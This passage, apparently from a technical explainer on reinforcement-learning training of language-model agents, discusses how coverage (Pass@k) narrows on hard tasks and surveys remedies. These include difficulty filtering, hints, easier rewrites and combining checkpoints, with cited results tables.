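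GapFT therefore suits an agent with a high Pass@k and a flat Pass@1, which is the reverse of a narrowed agent. Keeping one short answer per problem might even reduce variety. A team with a narrowed agent could still adapt the selection idea by running a short round of SFT on an earlier checkpoint's successes, using training tasks that the later checkpoint fails, but Liu, Qian and Chen didn't test this. On Llama, their method also caused more failures than random selection on problems the model had already solved, so some familiar tasks should stay in the mix.

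### More training on rarely solved tasks

A rising average can hide a lack of progress on hard tasks. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's performance on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 as it trained on mathematics. He labelled a question hard if the model failed all 32 attempts before training, and split the rest evenly into medium and easy, which started with average success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%. The model improved dramatically on the easy questions, but at the end of training it still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard ones.

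He calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will receive more. A task the agent never solves has no successes to lose, so the effect counts as narrowing only when progress on easy tasks also makes the agent worse at tasks it rarely solves.

Noukhovitch's remedy, Never Give Up, is a training method for hard problems, which he applies to mathematics and code. Any method that keeps trying such problems needs many attempts. A task with a 1% success rate takes 100 attempts on average to solve once, and one with a 0.1% rate takes 1,000. If sampling runs alongside training, the policy may also have changed by the time an attempt succeeds, so the update would be based on an attempt from an older version of the policy.

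Larger groups are the simplest way to catch rare successes, but a modest increase may not help. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that medium-sized groups are the most likely to produce an update that misses a rare solution. Suppose 60% of attempts find a common solution, 1% find a rare one, and 39% fail. The chance of an update that misses the rare solution is then 47% for a group of two, 91% for eight, 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. This may be why groups of 4, 8 and 16 made so little difference in Yang and colleagues' crossover runs. Instead of using very large groups, *F-GRPO* gives less weight to tasks that the model often solves.

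A team can also change which tasks it trains on. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that ordinary training favours problems the model is already likely to solve and suppresses the others, and that choosing problems it was less likely to solve raised Pass@k. The model still needs to solve these problems some of the time. In one of Yang's runs, problems solved in one to six of eight attempts had gained 16 to 18 points when they next came up in training, while problems at the two extremes had gained only five and two points.

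Difficulty filters can discard tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Yu and colleagues gave their model eight attempts at each problem and dropped every problem with no successes or no failures. A 7-billion-parameter agent that had stopped improving on the full dataset improved with this filter, but the filter would also drop 85% of problems with a true success rate of 2%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that part of the reported difference between learnable and "unlearnable" problems disappeared when both had the same number of samples. A team should therefore retest a task before excluding it permanently.

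### Hard tasks and primacy bias

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on hard problems protects coverage. Primacy bias is a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, here during pretraining. They divided a set of competition problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each part for 512 steps. The table gives Pass@128 on three test sets.

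| | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Trained on all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Trained on easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Trained on hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

In Nguyen and colleagues' table, training on hard problems prevented most of the loss in coverage that came from training on all problems, but this is weaker than their conclusion that hard problems expand coverage. Compared with the base model, coverage fell by an average of 2.4 points after training on all problems and changed by an average of about 0.1 points after training on hard ones, where the gain on MATH500 amounts to a single problem.

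Their definition of "hard" also depends on hindsight. They first removed every problem that a fully trained model still couldn't solve, which a team can't do in the middle of a training run.

Longer training on the hard problems made the model forget easy ones, so both average accuracy and overall Pass@k fell between steps 512 and 2,048. Over the same period, Pass@128 kept rising on the problems that the base model had never solved. A team would have needed both the overall score and the score on the hard problems to see the damage and the progress.

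The proposed cause is that reinforcement learning normally changes a model very little. Nguyen and colleagues predicted each trained model's outputs with a linear approximation around its starting weights. The predictions were nearly exact for four models trained by reinforcement learning and far off for two trained by SFT. If hard problems need larger changes, the model will improve on them late in training, and the changes may harm what it already does well. However, the SFT models may have had much more training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the type of training made the difference.

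The same pattern appeared in a small image classifier pretrained with controlled class frequencies. Training on the rare classes widened coverage at first, then narrowed it as the classifier forgot the common ones. Together with the language-model results, this is a reason to add hard tasks to the mix without removing the easy ones, and to track the two groups separately.

### When every attempt fails

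Tasks the agent has not yet solved need outside help beyond ordinary training. *QuestA* (2025) adds part of a solution to the question as a hint. The paper explains that if an attempt succeeds with probability δ, the agent needs on the order of 1/δ attempts to get a success it can learn from. At δ = 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. If a hint raises δ to 5%, the first success takes 20 attempts on average.

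*POPE* (2026) also uses privileged information of this kind, and describes training without it as a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. Someone has to supply the partial solutions, and the agent then has to succeed without them. An agent could get similar help by starting an attempt from a saved state halfway through an earlier success.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) makes the task easier instead. Ordinary GRPO brought little or no improvement on problems that a model had failed 64 times. Rewriting them in easier formats raised accuracy, and finetuning on the successes also improved the model's performance on the original versions. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) leaves the problems unchanged but ranks the failed attempts, so that a group without a success still produces an update. This improved Pass@k, but a poor ranking could teach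 the model to produce attempts that look more promising but still fail.

Hard problems may also need longer training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that they can stay unsolved for hundreds or thousands of steps before performance suddenly improves. It recommends starting with a reward for partial progress and replaying earlier successes. This approach suits programming because unit tests can score an incomplete solution, and many agent tasks have milestones that can be scored in a similar way.

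### Keeping an earlier checkpoint

The easiest remedy is to stop training sooner or return to a checkpoint from before Pass@k fell. Nguyen and colleagues' hard-problem run had higher average accuracy and overall Pass@k at step 512 than at step 2,048, so the extra training was worthwhile only if the main goal was to solve previously unsolved problems. In Yue and colleagues' run, the first 150 steps brought most of the gain in Pass@1 on new problems and hardly any of the loss in Pass@256.

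A fall in Pass@k doesn't always last. In Cheng and colleagues' run, Pass@k began to recover after step 160. If the budget allows, the team can save the good checkpoint, let the run continue for a while, and start a second run from that checkpoint with one change to the training.

A product that can check its answers may not have to choose between two checkpoints. In the invented run with 100 tasks, suppose the step-1,000 agent makes the first attempt at each task, and the step-400 agent makes the other seven if that attempt fails:

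| | First attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Step 400 only | 42.0% | 75.0% |
| Step 1,000 only | 44.1% | 65.8% |
| Step 1,000 once, then step 400 | 44.1% | 74.1% |

The combination keeps the whole gain in Pass@1 and loses less than one point of Pass@8. The team has to run two models instead of one but doesn't have to train anything.
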